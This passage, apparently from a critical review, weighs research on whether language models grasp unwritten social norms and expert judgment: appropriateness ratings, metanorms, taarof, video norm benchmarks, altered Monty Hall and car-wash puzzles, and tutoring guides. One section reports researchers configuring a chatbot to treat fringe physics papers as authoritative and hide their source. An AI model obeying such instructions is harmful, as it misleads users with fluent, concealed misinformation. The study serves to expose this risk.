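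In the slides, Shalizi also says that models do badly with small languages and with traditions that are unwritten, offline, secretive or genuinely new. They may learn only a tradition's outward forms, without its inner structure or its significance for people, though he allows that some traditions may have nothing but outward forms. An apology at the start of a meeting is mostly formula, and a model that produced it at the right moment would be missing very little. But it could do that without knowing that the new director will take the usual apology as sarcasm.

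Cheng focuses on the form in which a network stores what it has learned, and says this knowledge could never have been written as rules. His example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for the butcher's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last stroke, and so on in a circle. Cheng thinks such knowledge is tacit because all the variables depend on each other continuously, while language and rules are made of separate pieces. A network can store it in its parameters, which are also continuous and affect one another.

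This is too strong as a claim about what is possible in principle. Polanyi's rule for cyclists fits on one line, even though it relates speed, imbalance and the curve of the path, which all vary continuously and affect each other. Physicists write equations for much more complicated systems. Cook Ding's skill is also mostly somatic, and Collins's regress argument about collective knowledge does not depend on whether the variables are continuous.

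Cheng makes a weaker claim that does help with the regress. He points out that people can tell that a watermelon is shaped more like a cantaloupe than a banana without being able to define its shape. A model can make the same kind of comparison with its embeddings. A walker who has to leave more room at night does not need another rule to decide whether dusk counts as night if they can judge how similar the two are. A model that has learned from a very large number of past cases may be able to extend them to new ones in the same way. Only testing can show whether the model and the group treat the same cases as similar.

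These accounts are mostly compatible, because a pattern can come from people, consist of formulas and be stored in a network in a form that nobody could write out. They lead to different expectations for cases with little precedent. Shalizi notes that models often learn short-cuts that work very badly on inputs unlike their training text, so he would expect a model to use a familiar formula where it doesn't fit. Cheng's view gives more reason to hope that a model's judgment will carry over to new cases. Suppose a company starts letting staff send software agents to meetings, and one agent connects ten minutes late. No tradition settles whether its owner should apologize, and the staff may not know either for the first few weeks.

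## Evidence from everyday social norms

A simple way to test whether models have picked up unstated norms is to ask them how appropriate an ordinary action is in an ordinary place and compare their answers with people's. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) did this with 555 scenarios. They used a method that psychologists introduced in 1974, combining 37 actions, such as laughing, reading, flirting and belching, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, a bus and a church. Most people could immediately judge how appropriate it is to do a jigsaw puzzle in a restroom, though few have ever written such a judgment down.

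The human answers came from a January 2023 survey in which 555 Americans each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Strimling and colleagues asked each model to imagine that people in the United States had rated a scenario and to estimate their average rating to two decimal places. They asked five times and averaged the estimates. They then scored every model and every person by how far their answers were, on average, from the mean human rating. They tested GPT-4.5 in May 2025 and repeated the study with three other models in August.

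| Model | Average distance from the mean rating | People it outperformed | People it outperformed with answers rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89 percent of the variance in the human averages, and GPT-5's accounted for 91 percent. GPT-5's estimates therefore rose and fell with people's ratings slightly more closely, even though they were further from the actual ratings.

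### Why a model can beat nearly everyone

This result is less impressive than it sounds because the score measures closeness to the average, and people were giving their own ratings, not trying to predict the average. The average for a typical scenario came from about 40 ratings and had a standard error of 0.32, which implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40, or 2 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a typical person's rating would be about 1.6 points from the average, while GPT-4.5's was 0.68 points away. By the same rough calculation, the average rating of about six Americans would be as close as GPT-4.5's.

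A person can depart from the average and still be a competent member. Suppose half of Americans rate praying aloud in a park at 9 and the other half rate it at 1. A model that answers 5 gets a perfect score, although nobody holds that view, and every person in the survey is four points off. A competent member would know that the question divides people, have some idea who is on which side, and look at who else was in the park before starting to pray, but the score measures none of this.

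Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks differ, but argue that people's ratings of appropriateness reflect what they think the shared norm is more than their own preferences. This is partly right, since people who enjoy belching would still rate it as inappropriate at a job interview. But people also disagree about what is appropriate, and some of them know that they are in a minority. It would be fairer to have people estimate the average too, as Strimling and colleagues suggest for future work.

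The result still counts against the prediction that a system without socialization must fail at such judgments, but how strongly depends partly on how hard the task is. A list of 52 ratings, one for each action's general acceptability and one for each place's permissiveness, would probably predict many of the averages, because fighting is unacceptable almost everywhere and almost anything is acceptable in one's own room. Strimling and colleagues do not report how well such a list would predict them. Scenarios where an action takes on a different meaning in a particular place are a better test, and the models made some of their worst errors on those.

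Americans gave reading in church, for example, an average rating of 6.43, presumably because they thought of hymn books and prayers. Claude Sonnet 4 estimated 2.35, GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73 and Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated 4.92, while GPT-5's estimate was too high. All four models rated mumbling at the movies between 1 and 2, but people gave it 4.00. People generally disapprove of mumbling, but in a cinema it is the considerate way to say something. All four models also overestimated how acceptable people find kissing at the movies. Strimling and colleagues suggest that books and films often show kissing in cinemas but seldom show the annoyance it causes, which would be a case of the reporting bias that Gordon and Van Durme described.

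The models tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between their errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60. Strimling and colleagues take this as a possible sign of what cannot be learned from text, but there are more mundane explanations. The models probably learned from much of the same text, and they all had to interpret the same short phrases. Chance error in the human averages also affects every model's score, although by a rough calculation it would produce a correlation of only a little over 0.1. Some of the largest errors were specific to particular models. GPT-4.5 was 4.70 points too low on waving to a friend in one's own room, while Claude Sonnet 4 was off by 0.13. On reading in class, Claude was 5.74 points too low, while GPT-5 was off by 0.19.

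These errors also suggest that the models had not memorized the ratings, since a model that had would not miss the rating for reading in class by nearly six points. The 1974 study has been in print for half a century, and the newer ratings were more than two years old when the tests began, so both could have been in the training data. The paper does not discuss whether they were. The models more likely learned the general pattern from other surveys, etiquette columns and complaints about other people's manners. Some of what they learned would then be knowledge that somebody had already stated, and the test cannot separate it from knowledge that nobody had stated.

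### What people do when someone breaks a norm

Members of a group also share expectations about how to react when someone breaks a norm. At a funeral, an aunt may give a mourner a sharp look for laughing at the wrong moment, but most people would expect a stranger in the back row to ignore it. Researchers call these expectations second-order norms, or metanorms.

Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, tested models on these norms with 450 short descriptions of breaches, such as a man wearing his brother's underwear. Each of 871 raters read three descriptions and said what the offender and any observers would feel, and which of eight things an observer would do and should do. The options included doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the offender, telling an authority, and offering praise. The raters answered separately for family and close friends, for acquaintances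 and co-workers, and for strangers. Six models answered the same questions: three large commercial models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) and three smaller open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B).

People expected more restraint from observers who were less close to the offender. Doing nothing made up 22 percent of their answers for family and close friends, 38 percent for acquaintances and 60 percent for strangers. Confrontation fell from 35 percent for family and close friends to 12.5 percent for acquaintances and 8 percent for strangers.

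The models expected more punishment than people did. The open models overestimated gossip among acquaintances by up to 66 percent, observers' anger by up to 27 percent and their disgust by up to 16 percent. The commercial models overestimated contempt among acquaintances and strangers by up to 18 percent. When asked what observers should do rather than what they would do, the models switched from gossip to telling the offender off, while people still preferred restraint. Shame and guilt made up about 19 percent of the emotions that people expected in an offender's family and close friends, but only 4 to 11 percent of those the models expected.

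The models had picked up part of the pattern, since the commercial ones and GPT-OSS predicted inaction more often when the observer was a stranger. Rai and colleagues also reduced the eight reactions to a single question, whether an observer would punish the offender at all. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model predicts punishments that people do not expect or misses ones they do. When predicting what observers would do, the models averaged roughly 0.7 to 0.8 for family and close friends but only 0.48 for strangers. Some of this drop comes from how F1 is calculated, because it tends to fall as the outcome being predicted becomes rarer, and people expect strangers to punish less often.

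The models' answers also varied less than people's. Their ratings of how strong an emotion would be clustered around the middle, while people used the whole range. All six models had significantly lower entropy, a measure of how evenly answers spread across the options. Some narrowing is unsurprising when a single model is compared with 871 people. But several models also treated punishment as almost certain once the observer's emotions were moderately strong, whereas in people's answers it became gradually more likely as the emotions grew stronger.

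The human answers are only expectations, and Rai and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how harshly others will react. If these raters did so too, the models are even further from what people actually do. Some scenarios had as few as three raters, so the human results are more reliable for broad categories than for single cases. A smaller study, *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), similarly reports that the five models it tested handled simple norms better than metanorms.

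The scenarios came from a public dataset of everyday situations, each with a rule of thumb about what is wrong with the behaviour. The models may well have seen these in training, which could have helped GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to rate how wrong each breach was about as people did. The ratings of people's reactions were new. Reporting bias may explain why the models predicted these less accurately, because people write about confronting someone more often than about letting a breach go. Rai and colleagues suspect both that the training text contains too much outrage and that post-training rewards decisive condemnation. Testing a model without post-training could help to separate these causes, but they did not do so.

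### Whose norms the average represents

Both studies measured American norms, and a national average can hide large differences between groups. In *Tastes without distinction*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined whether models can reproduce such differences when standing in for particular people. They described 9,249 respondents from a 2012 American survey to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 by age, sex, race, education, income and other traits, and asked which of 17 kinds of music each person liked.

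The simulated people liked too many kinds of music, and their tastes did not go together the way real people's do. The models also caricatured racial and gender differences in taste and brought back outdated associations between class and taste. Models can misrepresent groups this badly and still get a total nearly right. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which simulated respondents gave Mitt Romney 39.1 percent of the vote in the 2012 presidential election, against 40.4 percent in the real survey.

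People tend to learn from their group what others like them listen to, although musical taste is not itself a norm. The study is weaker evidence about groups in Collins's sense, because people who share an age, a race and an income may never have met. A model might do better with a group that has its own body of writing, such as gravitational-wave physicists, than with one defined by a list of demographic facts.

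### Taarof

Taarof is an Iranian system of ritual politeness in which what people say often differs from what they mean. At the end of a ride, a taxi driver may tell the passenger to be his guest this time, and the passenger should insist on paying. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) tests models on taarof with 450 role-play scenarios. Each is set in Iran, gives the model a role, and ends with a remark for it to answer. About 70 percent of the scenarios call for taarof, and in the rest it would be a mistake. For example, when an employee who has brought a traditional drink to a meeting offers some to the chief executive, the executive should accept.

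The models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B, and a version of Llama with extra training on Persian text. GPT-4 judged whether each reply did what the scenario called for, and its judgments matched human ones on 94 percent of a sample of 50. For comparison, 33 people answered 30 of the scenarios. They included heritage speakers, who typically grow up with a language at home while living in another country.

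| Who answered | Correct where taarof was called for | Correct where it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

On these figures, the models did about as well as foreigners. Ordinary politeness did not help much. An automatic classifier rated 84.5 percent of Llama's replies as polite, but only 41.7 percent of them were what an Iranian would expect.

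Scores rose sharply when Gohari Sadr and colleagues translated the scenarios into Persian. DeepSeek V3 went from 36.6 to 68.6 percent, which is higher than the heritage speakers scored on the standard version, and GPT-4o gained 33 points. So the models had learned a fair amount about taarof but were failing to use it in English, whereas someone brought up in Tehran would still refuse the driver's offer if the conversation were in English. Deleting the words "in Iran" from the English prompts made little difference to the larger models, which suggests that they had hardly been using that information.

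Twelve examples in the prompt also raised Llama's score from 37.2 to 57.6 percent on scenarios that called for taarof. Further training on pairs of better and worse replies raised it to 79.5 percent, close to the native speakers' score. The trained model also went from 17 to 19 correct on the 27 test scenarios where taarof was out of place, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. But GPT-4 wrote some of the training replies and graded the test, so part of the gain may come from learning what GPT-4 accepts.

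It is not clear how much of this knowledge is collective in Collins's sense. The researchers took the expected replies from 15 academic and cultural sources, so the test covers the part of taarof that people have already written down. Native speakers departed from these replies about 18 percent of the time. Some may have made mistakes, and others may have judged correctly that the driver meant what he said. The test counts both as errors, so it cannot detect judgment that goes beyond the written sources.

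A model can also give a correct reply for the wrong reason. GPT-4o scored 43.6 percent when the other person was a woman and 30.9 percent when it was a man, although the same reply was appropriate in both cases. In one scenario, it insisted on paying a woman's restaurant bill, and its stated reason was that men customarily pay. Some non-Iranian participants reasoned the same way.

### Noticing that a norm applies

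A question about how appropriate it is to whistle in an elevator already singles out the whistling as what matters, whereas people in an elevator have to notice that for themselves among everything else going on. Video comes closer to that situation. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) has 1,853 multiple-choice questions about clips filmed from the camera wearer's point of view. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the wearer has to balance helping against staying safe. The best of the five options is to get to dry ground first.

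People chose both the right action and the right reason 92.4 percent of the time, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so 53.7 percent of the time. When the models got a written description of the scene instead of the video, the best score was 41.5 percent, so the descriptions seem to have left out details that mattered. Rezaei and colleagues reviewed the models' reasoning on 100 of the tasks and attributed over 70 percent of the errors to faulty reasoning about norms and under 25 percent to misperceiving the scene. All their annotators were American, so the right answers reflect American judgments even where the clips come from elsewhere.

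Newer models do better. *EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on a selection of 543 of the questions, and it chose the right action 66.9 percent of the time. This score is not comparable with the 92.4 percent for people, because it covered only selected questions and did not count the reasons. GPT-4o chose the right action 56.7 percent of the time on the same selection but only 45.1 percent of the time in the original study, so the newer test was probably easier.

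Jung and colleagues then replaced the option "none of the above" with something that another person in the clip was doing. Gemini's accuracy fell to 32.4 percent, compared with 62.6 percent when the new option came from an unrelated clip. On their own set of scenes, GPT-5.4 got 66.1 percent of the questions right, and a human annotator got 94.5 percent of a sample right. One picture in the set shows a baseball game from the umpire's position behind home plate, and a model answered that it should hold the bat ready. Proper behavior depends on a person's role, so a model that mistakes its role will apply the wrong norm even if it knows the rules of baseball.

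Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NoRA*, object that multiple-choice questions remove the hardest part of the task, since people in real situations have to come up with the options themselves. They also found that people often disagreed with EgoNormia's answers. For a clip of someone mowing a lawn, the benchmark's answer is to rake up the clippings, while their annotators thought the person wearing the camera should finish mowing the strip. This makes the human score of 92.4 percent harder to interpret, because people may agree on the best of five options and still think they would do none of them.

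Li and colleagues showed 12 models frames from about five seconds of video and asked them to propose actions themselves. When also asked for facts and reasons, the models were generally better at describing the relevant facts than at finding the actions that the annotators considered reasonable. This suggests that a model can recognize what is in a scene without recognizing what to do about it. But most situations allow many reasonable actions, and the scoring penalized any that differed from the annotators' choices. Three people who tried 30 of the clips scored an average of 0.257 out of 1 for how closely their chosen action matched the annotators', while the models scored between 0.28 and 0.39 on the full set when asked simply for an action. The scoring method is a more plausible explanation for this gap than the people being worse at everyday life than the models.

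Some of the models' errors on scenes come from difficulty reading images. *NormViz* (2026) tested 21 models on images of norms from 16 countries, and written descriptions of the images raised one small model's score from 5.0 to 30.1 percent. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, GPT-4o got 98.75 percent right from text and 92.5 percent from images. Better vision should close this part of the gap.

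A separate test is needed to show whether a model recognizes that a norm applies when nobody has asked about one. The test would give the model an ordinary job, with instructions that don't mention manners. For example, the model might have to send a client a reminder about an unpaid invoice, with access to a calendar showing that the funeral of the client's father is that morning. Most people who saw the entry would wait a few days without being told to.

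## Evidence from changed contexts and expert judgment

The invoice test would show whether a funeral changes how a model does an ordinary job. A quicker test is to change the setting of a problem with a famous answer, so that the answer may no longer be right. Collins and Thorne tried this on 20 models in the last week of April 2025, using a probability puzzle named after the game-show host Monty Hall.

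In the original puzzle, one of three boxes holds a car and the other two hold goats. A contestant picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to show a goat and offers to let the contestant switch to box B. Staying wins the car only if the first pick was right, which has probability 1/3. If the first pick was wrong, the host could only show the other goat, so the car is in the remaining box. Switching therefore wins with probability 2/3.

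In the new version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. They may have no petrol for a car, but they could milk or eat a goat. The odds are unchanged, so a contestant who wants a goat does better by staying, which wins one with probability 2/3, than by switching, which does so with probability 1/3.

All 20 models' answers recommended that the contestant switch, and none mentioned that a survivor might prefer a goat. Seven mentioned the apocalypse, but only in passing or to say that the logic was the same. All ten people whose answers Collins and Thorne counted raised the possibility that a survivor might prefer a goat. One wanted to switch to box C, where the goat had already been revealed. Two thought the odds between the closed boxes were even, a mistake that appeared in none of the models' answers.

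### Why the apocalypse result is hard to interpret

Collins and Thorne received 14 human replies and discarded four, two because they disputed the standard solution and two because they gave an answer without explaining it. One of the unexplained answers was just "yes", which was also the models' answer, though the models showed their working. Leaving it out may make the people look more alike than they were. But even if all four missed the point about goats, ten of the 14 people saw it and none of the models did. The models were also less varied than you might expect from their number, since six were versions of ChatGPT and four were versions of Gemini.

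A bigger problem is that Collins and Thorne explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people before asking them about the survivors. Someone who has just heard the solution, and then hears the same question with an apocalypse added, will reasonably suspect that the apocalypse matters to the answer. The models got the question on its own. Collins and Thorne could easily have given the models the same introduction, but they do not report doing so.

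People also have to learn to ignore the irrelevant details in a puzzle, as children do when they solve arithmetic word problems. Nearly everything written about Monty Hall treats it as the same kind of puzzle, so a model that ignores the apocalypse is following a convention that few textbooks state. That looks rather like a group's tacit knowledge. The human respondents followed a different convention, the one for trick questions. The best reply would probably have given the odds for both prizes, as some of the respondents did.

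### Glass doors and a dead cat

Colin Fraser posed a precursor to the apocalypse puzzle in 2023, when he told ChatGPT that the doors in the Monty Hall game were made of glass. It still advised switching, though the contestant could look for the car. About a year later, models were answering correctly. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online or developers had added a correction by hand, not because the models had become better at reasoning.

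Collins then tried a version with ordinary doors in which the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and the paper acknowledges that how it did so "remains a puzzle". The paper's explanation does not easily account for this result. Presumably nobody had discussed this version online, so the model must have applied something from other cases, at least the idea that a visible clue overrides the odds. If discussion of one variation helps a model with others that nobody has discussed, the model has learned more than the answer to that variation.

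Collins and Thorne use "overshadowing" to describe a model giving the dominant standard answer to a question despite a change in the question. They take two examples from Nikhil Anand, who gave GPT-4o altered puzzles. One changed Schrödinger's thought experiment so that the cat was already dead when it went into the box with a radioactive isotope. GPT-4o still put the chance that the cat was alive at 50 percent. The other changed the riddle about a farmer crossing a river with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage so that he had only the goat. GPT-4o still had him take the goat across and then come back, as the original riddle requires.

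They note that overshadowing might explain the apocalypse answers too. Text is full of stories in which civilization collapses and people want livestock, so a model could easily have learned that a goat would be worth more than a car. If the familiar solution overrode this knowledge, the test shows a failure to use it rather than a lack of it. One could check by asking the same models, with no boxes and no host, whether a survivor would rather have a goat or a car. Collins and Thorne do not report asking this.

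Collins and Thorne predicted that models would handle the puzzle differently within a year or two, because people would have discussed it by then, or sooner if developers intervened. Rerunning it on current models would therefore settle very little, since answers that mention the goat would fit this prediction and answers that omit it would repeat the original failure.

Evidence could count against the paper's claim that models fail as soon as they meet new kinds of questions that nobody has discussed in writing. To test it, someone could write a few dozen new variations on old puzzles, keep them off the internet, and put them to several generations of models without web access. If later models did better, discussion of those puzzles could not be the reason. In a more cautious version of the claim, Collins and Thorne accept that better design and training can improve models, and say only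 that discussion explains one class of apparent improvements. This version is more plausible, but it would be hard to find a result that contradicted it.

### Knowing a fact and using it

A new question of roughly the right kind arose by accident in February 2026, when a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away (*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, 2026). All four told him to walk, although the car has to be there to be washed. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up in which only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials.

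Li and colleagues point out that a correct answer is also ambiguous. A model might say "drive" because it has taken into account that the car must be there, or because it is biased towards driving whatever the question. Changing the question so that the car isn't needed distinguishes the two. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk.

They therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a few words. In one version of each pair, an unstated obstacle rules out the tempting option, and in the other it doesn't. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for instance, can turn something too heavy to carry into something that isn't. The score is the difference between how often a model allows for the obstacle when it is there and how often it does so when it isn't. A model that always says "drive" scores zero. These are the results for four of the ten models and for the human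 raters:

| | Allowed for the obstacle when it was there | Allowed for it when it wasn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 points |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 points |

All ten models reported obstacles that weren't there more often than they missed real ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than the raters, even though selecting questions by rater agreement inflated the raters' score. Models still often missed the obstacle in questions like the car wash one, where something has to be at the destination.

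Li and colleagues also tested seven open models with the car wash at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A model that fully understood the problem would favour driving at every distance. Each model's preference for walking fell with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, but started lower. Six of the seven preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got the answer right, but mainly because it had only a weak preference for walking anywhere, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

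The apocalypse test had no matching control, such as a Monty Hall game on a cruise ship, where the setting should make no difference. People who look for a catch in the apocalypse version might look for one in the ship version too, and decide that the contestant has nowhere to put a car. If so, the human answers would partly reflect a habit of finding significance in odd details, which is the kind of error the models made most often in the paired test.

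In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models that fail such questions lack the relevant knowledge or just don't apply it. They assembled 1,145 requests that cannot work and surrounded the reason with numbers that could lead a model to calculate instead of noticing it. For example, one person wants to carry water in a slotted spoon, and another hopes to pay with a photograph of banknotes. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8 percent of the time. This score is a poor guide to performance in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues deliberately chose questions that models got wrong.

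The models' behavior after noticing a problem is more informative. GLM-5.1 avoided the trap in 27.1 percent of cases, but in another 44 percent it recognized the trap and went along with the request anyway. When the researchers asked about such cases without the surrounding task, models could often state the relevant fact. Wu and colleagues conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models already have. That seems right for cases where the models recognized the problem, but this is weaker evidence about the replies that missed it altogether.

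The failures don't seem to be specifically social either. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on traps about rules and institutions, such as the banknotes (63.1 percent), and worst on traps where a tool lacked a property it needed, such as the spoon (30.3 percent). GPT-5.5 did a little better on the tool traps (52.8 percent) than on the rule traps (46.4 percent). If models mainly lacked what people learn by living in a society, both should have done worse on the rule traps.

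The wording around a question can also greatly change a model's answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving to the car wash in all 100 trials when its prompt contained only a reasoning procedure called STAR. When the procedure was part of longer prompts like those used in commercial products, the model recommended driving in six of 20 trials with one prompt and in none of 20 with another. In five trials, it mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash but still did not recommend driving.

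The models in the apocalypse test probably had the information that goats are useful when there is no petrol, so the result is poor evidence for a gap in what text contains. But having this information doesn't show that the models have what Collins means by collective tacit knowledge, because much of what competent members of a society know is how to recognize which facts matter without being told. For example, a cyclist who can describe how Delhi drivers behave but doesn't use that information in traffic doesn't know how to ride in Delhi.

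### The paper that physicists ignored

Scientists have to judge what matters whenever they decide what to read. Collins once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor, who argued that detectors like LIGO's, in which the light travels through a vacuum, could not detect the waves. One of them remarked that the author "knows how to write a scientific paper". They still chose not to study it. From their answers and his own knowledge of the field, Collins drew up eight grounds for ignoring it, which Collins and Thorne reprint:

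1. The physicists' training had directed their attention elsewhere.
2. Something about the style was wrong, in ways they could not fully spell out.
3. They had never heard of the journal.
4. They had never heard of the author.
5. They had not come across this article or anything like it by him.
6. He had achieved little in science.
7. The journal and the paper drew on a small circle of authors who cited each other.
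8. It was a typical cranky attack on relativity, a cause whose time had passed.

Collins supplied the first criterion himself, and the physicists supplied the others. Collins and Thorne describe these criteria as almost entirely tacit, which seems too strong, because a model trained on the field's literature has evidence about most of them. Nobody cites the journal, the author's name hardly appears, and the literature contains many rebuttals of earlier attacks on relativity.

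Someone could even turn the seventh ground into an index of self-citation. Collins and Thorne reply that it would be hard to know where to set the limit, and wonder whether their own paper would pass, given how often it cites Collins. That is a good reply. The inputs are mostly public, but there is no written rule for weighing them, so the weighing is the tacit part. The physicists knew that they might be wrong, and one mentioned "the risk in missing an unknown Einstein". Collins and Thorne add that physicists considered Joe Weber's wild claims about the sensitivity of his detectors because he had earned their respect.

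They also argue that physicists would not want to replace their judgment with a statistical measure of what the field attends to, because such a measure would rule out anything new. This is a strong objection to counting citations, but less clearly one to using a model that has learned from the record how earlier odd ideas fared, including the few that turned out to be right.

Collins and Thorne base their argument on models' lack of access to physicists' private talk. They do not report asking any model to judge the paper, although the You On AI Encyclopedia's *Collins and Thorne (2026)* claims that they did, and that the models produced plausible arguments but could not reproduce the physicists' reasoning.

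This experiment would be worth running with new papers, since Collins's published description of this one may be in the models' training data. Researchers could mix fringe papers with ordinary ones and with unorthodox ones that physicists privately thought worth reading, then ask both models and physicists which to read. Removing the names of authors and journals from half of the papers would show how much the models and the physicists each relied on reputation. Telling fringe papers from ordinary ones would probably be easy. The unorthodox papers would be the most informative, because a model that simply followed the consensus would reject the ones the physicists kept.

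### A chatbot with ten fringe papers

Collins has since worked with two physicists, Hartmut Grote and Patrick Sutton, on how models deal with doubtful physics. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) first tried to trick a set of models. They told the models that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling together, and asked for a write-up suitable for a physics journal.

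The story contains two errors. The first is that a neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, which only one or two of the models identified. The second, which none identified, is that LIGO could not have detected the pair. Heavier objects orbit each other more slowly before they merge, so their waves have a lower frequency. If the black hole isn't spinning, the frequency at the last stable orbit is roughly 4,400 hertz divided by the total mass in solar masses. For this pair that is about 4 hertz, and LIGO can detect very little below 10. LIGO's templates for recognizing such signals therefore don't include a pair like this one.

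Collins and colleagues treat this as a lack of the understanding that comes from working with the experiment. The answers to another question support their view more strongly. When they asked about a "breathing" wave, which would expand and contract space symmetrically, some models made suggestions that ignored basic facts physicists rarely need to write down, such as that nobody can turn a large detector round or know in advance where a wave will come from.

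But LIGO's frequency range is published, and anyone can do the division. The prompt also presented the detection as a fact and asked for a paper about it, much as Wu and colleagues' test asked models to do an impossible task. A model may have followed a false premise that it would have rejected if asked directly whether LIGO could detect such a pair. Collins and colleagues do not report asking that. They do say that their questions took a good deal of expertise to think of, and that this perhaps makes the mistakes less surprising.

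Their main demonstration used viXra, an online archive of mostly unorthodox papers, named by reversing "arXiv", the main physics preprint server. The physicists chose ten viXra papers on gravitational waves and ten on the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that measures the strength of electromagnetism and that no accepted theory explains. The team uploaded each set to its own customized version of ChatGPT 5.1. They told the chatbots to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each topic, and the model did not need retraining.

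As instructed, one chatbot answered that the fine-structure constant follows from deeper laws, and listed ten of them. The other answered that the signals LIGO detected were real, but were oscillations in a field rather than ripples in spacetime. Two experts scored the full answers out of ten for correctness. On the six gravitational-wave questions, the fringe chatbot averaged 1.4 and ordinary ChatGPT 5.1 averaged 7.9. The authors who were not physicists could not have told the difference without help.

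This result is a useful warning against treating fluency as a sign of expertise, but it is much weaker evidence about tacit knowledge. A physicist who had to write a spoof under the same instructions could also produce fluent nonsense and still be able to recognize a fringe paper. The instructions ruled out the comparison with mainstream work that would have shown whether the model could tell fringe from mainstream physics. A better test would upload the same papers without instructions on how to treat them and ask the same questions. If the chatbot warned the user about its sources, it would show some of the judgment that Collins and colleagues say models lack.

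Ordinary ChatGPT's good marks are also evidence. Collins and colleagues explain them by saying that mainstream views dominate online material on technical subjects. These questions were easy in that respect, because physicists settled long ago whether gravitational waves exist.

### Whether models can explain experts better than experts

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) reaches a far more optimistic conclusion from a study of maths tutoring. The study used conversations from online lessons in which a young pupil makes a mistake, each with one reply from a novice tutor and another from an expert. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step framework. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations and asked it to extract the experts' thinking, which produced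 an eight-step guide. They also had it write a guide without giving it any conversations.

The next experiment compared the guides as training for 456 people who had never tutored maths. Each participant read one guide, or none, and replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies out of ten for usefulness and caring. Participants who read no guide scored on average 0.84 points below the experts. Those who read the experts' framework scored 0.43 below, and those who read the guide drawn from the conversations scored 0.09 above. The guide that GPT-4o wrote without conversations did no better than the experts' framework.

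This suggests that the conversations contained something the experts had not said in interviews. The most obvious candidate is kindness. The guide's second step is to acknowledge the pupil's effort, and its last is to end on an encouraging note, whereas the experts' framework lists encouragement as one of many strategies. The experts may have encouraged pupils so habitually that they didn't think to mention it, which would make it relational rather than collective tacit knowledge.

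The claim in the title is harder to accept. The experts' framework asks a tutor to choose a type of error, a strategy and an intention from lists, so it reads more like a form for classifying replies than advice to a beginner. The experts might have done better if asked to write a one-page guide. Cho and colleagues also had GPT-4o write replies using ordinary tip sheets from two universities' websites, and these scored about as well overall as the replies it wrote using its own guide from the conversations. That guide led to more useful replies, but one of the tip sheets led to more caring ones. So a good part of this tacit knowledge was already on the internet.

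In a replication of the part where models write the replies, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not do significantly better with a guide drawn from the conversations than with one they had written unaided. The models may already have known what could be learned from the conversations, or the scoring may reward a general manner that they have anyway. Eight experienced tutors ranked a sample of 40 replies in broadly the same order as GPT-4o (correlation 0.71), though they agreed less on usefulness (0.54), and nobody measured whether pupils learned more.

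For collective tacit knowledge, the study supports only the limited claim that a model, given a record of what skilled people did, can sometimes state a pattern that those people did not state themselves. The scorers never had to judge what a tutor learns by belonging to a particular school, such as which children hear "great try" as an insult.

### Settled and unsettled fields

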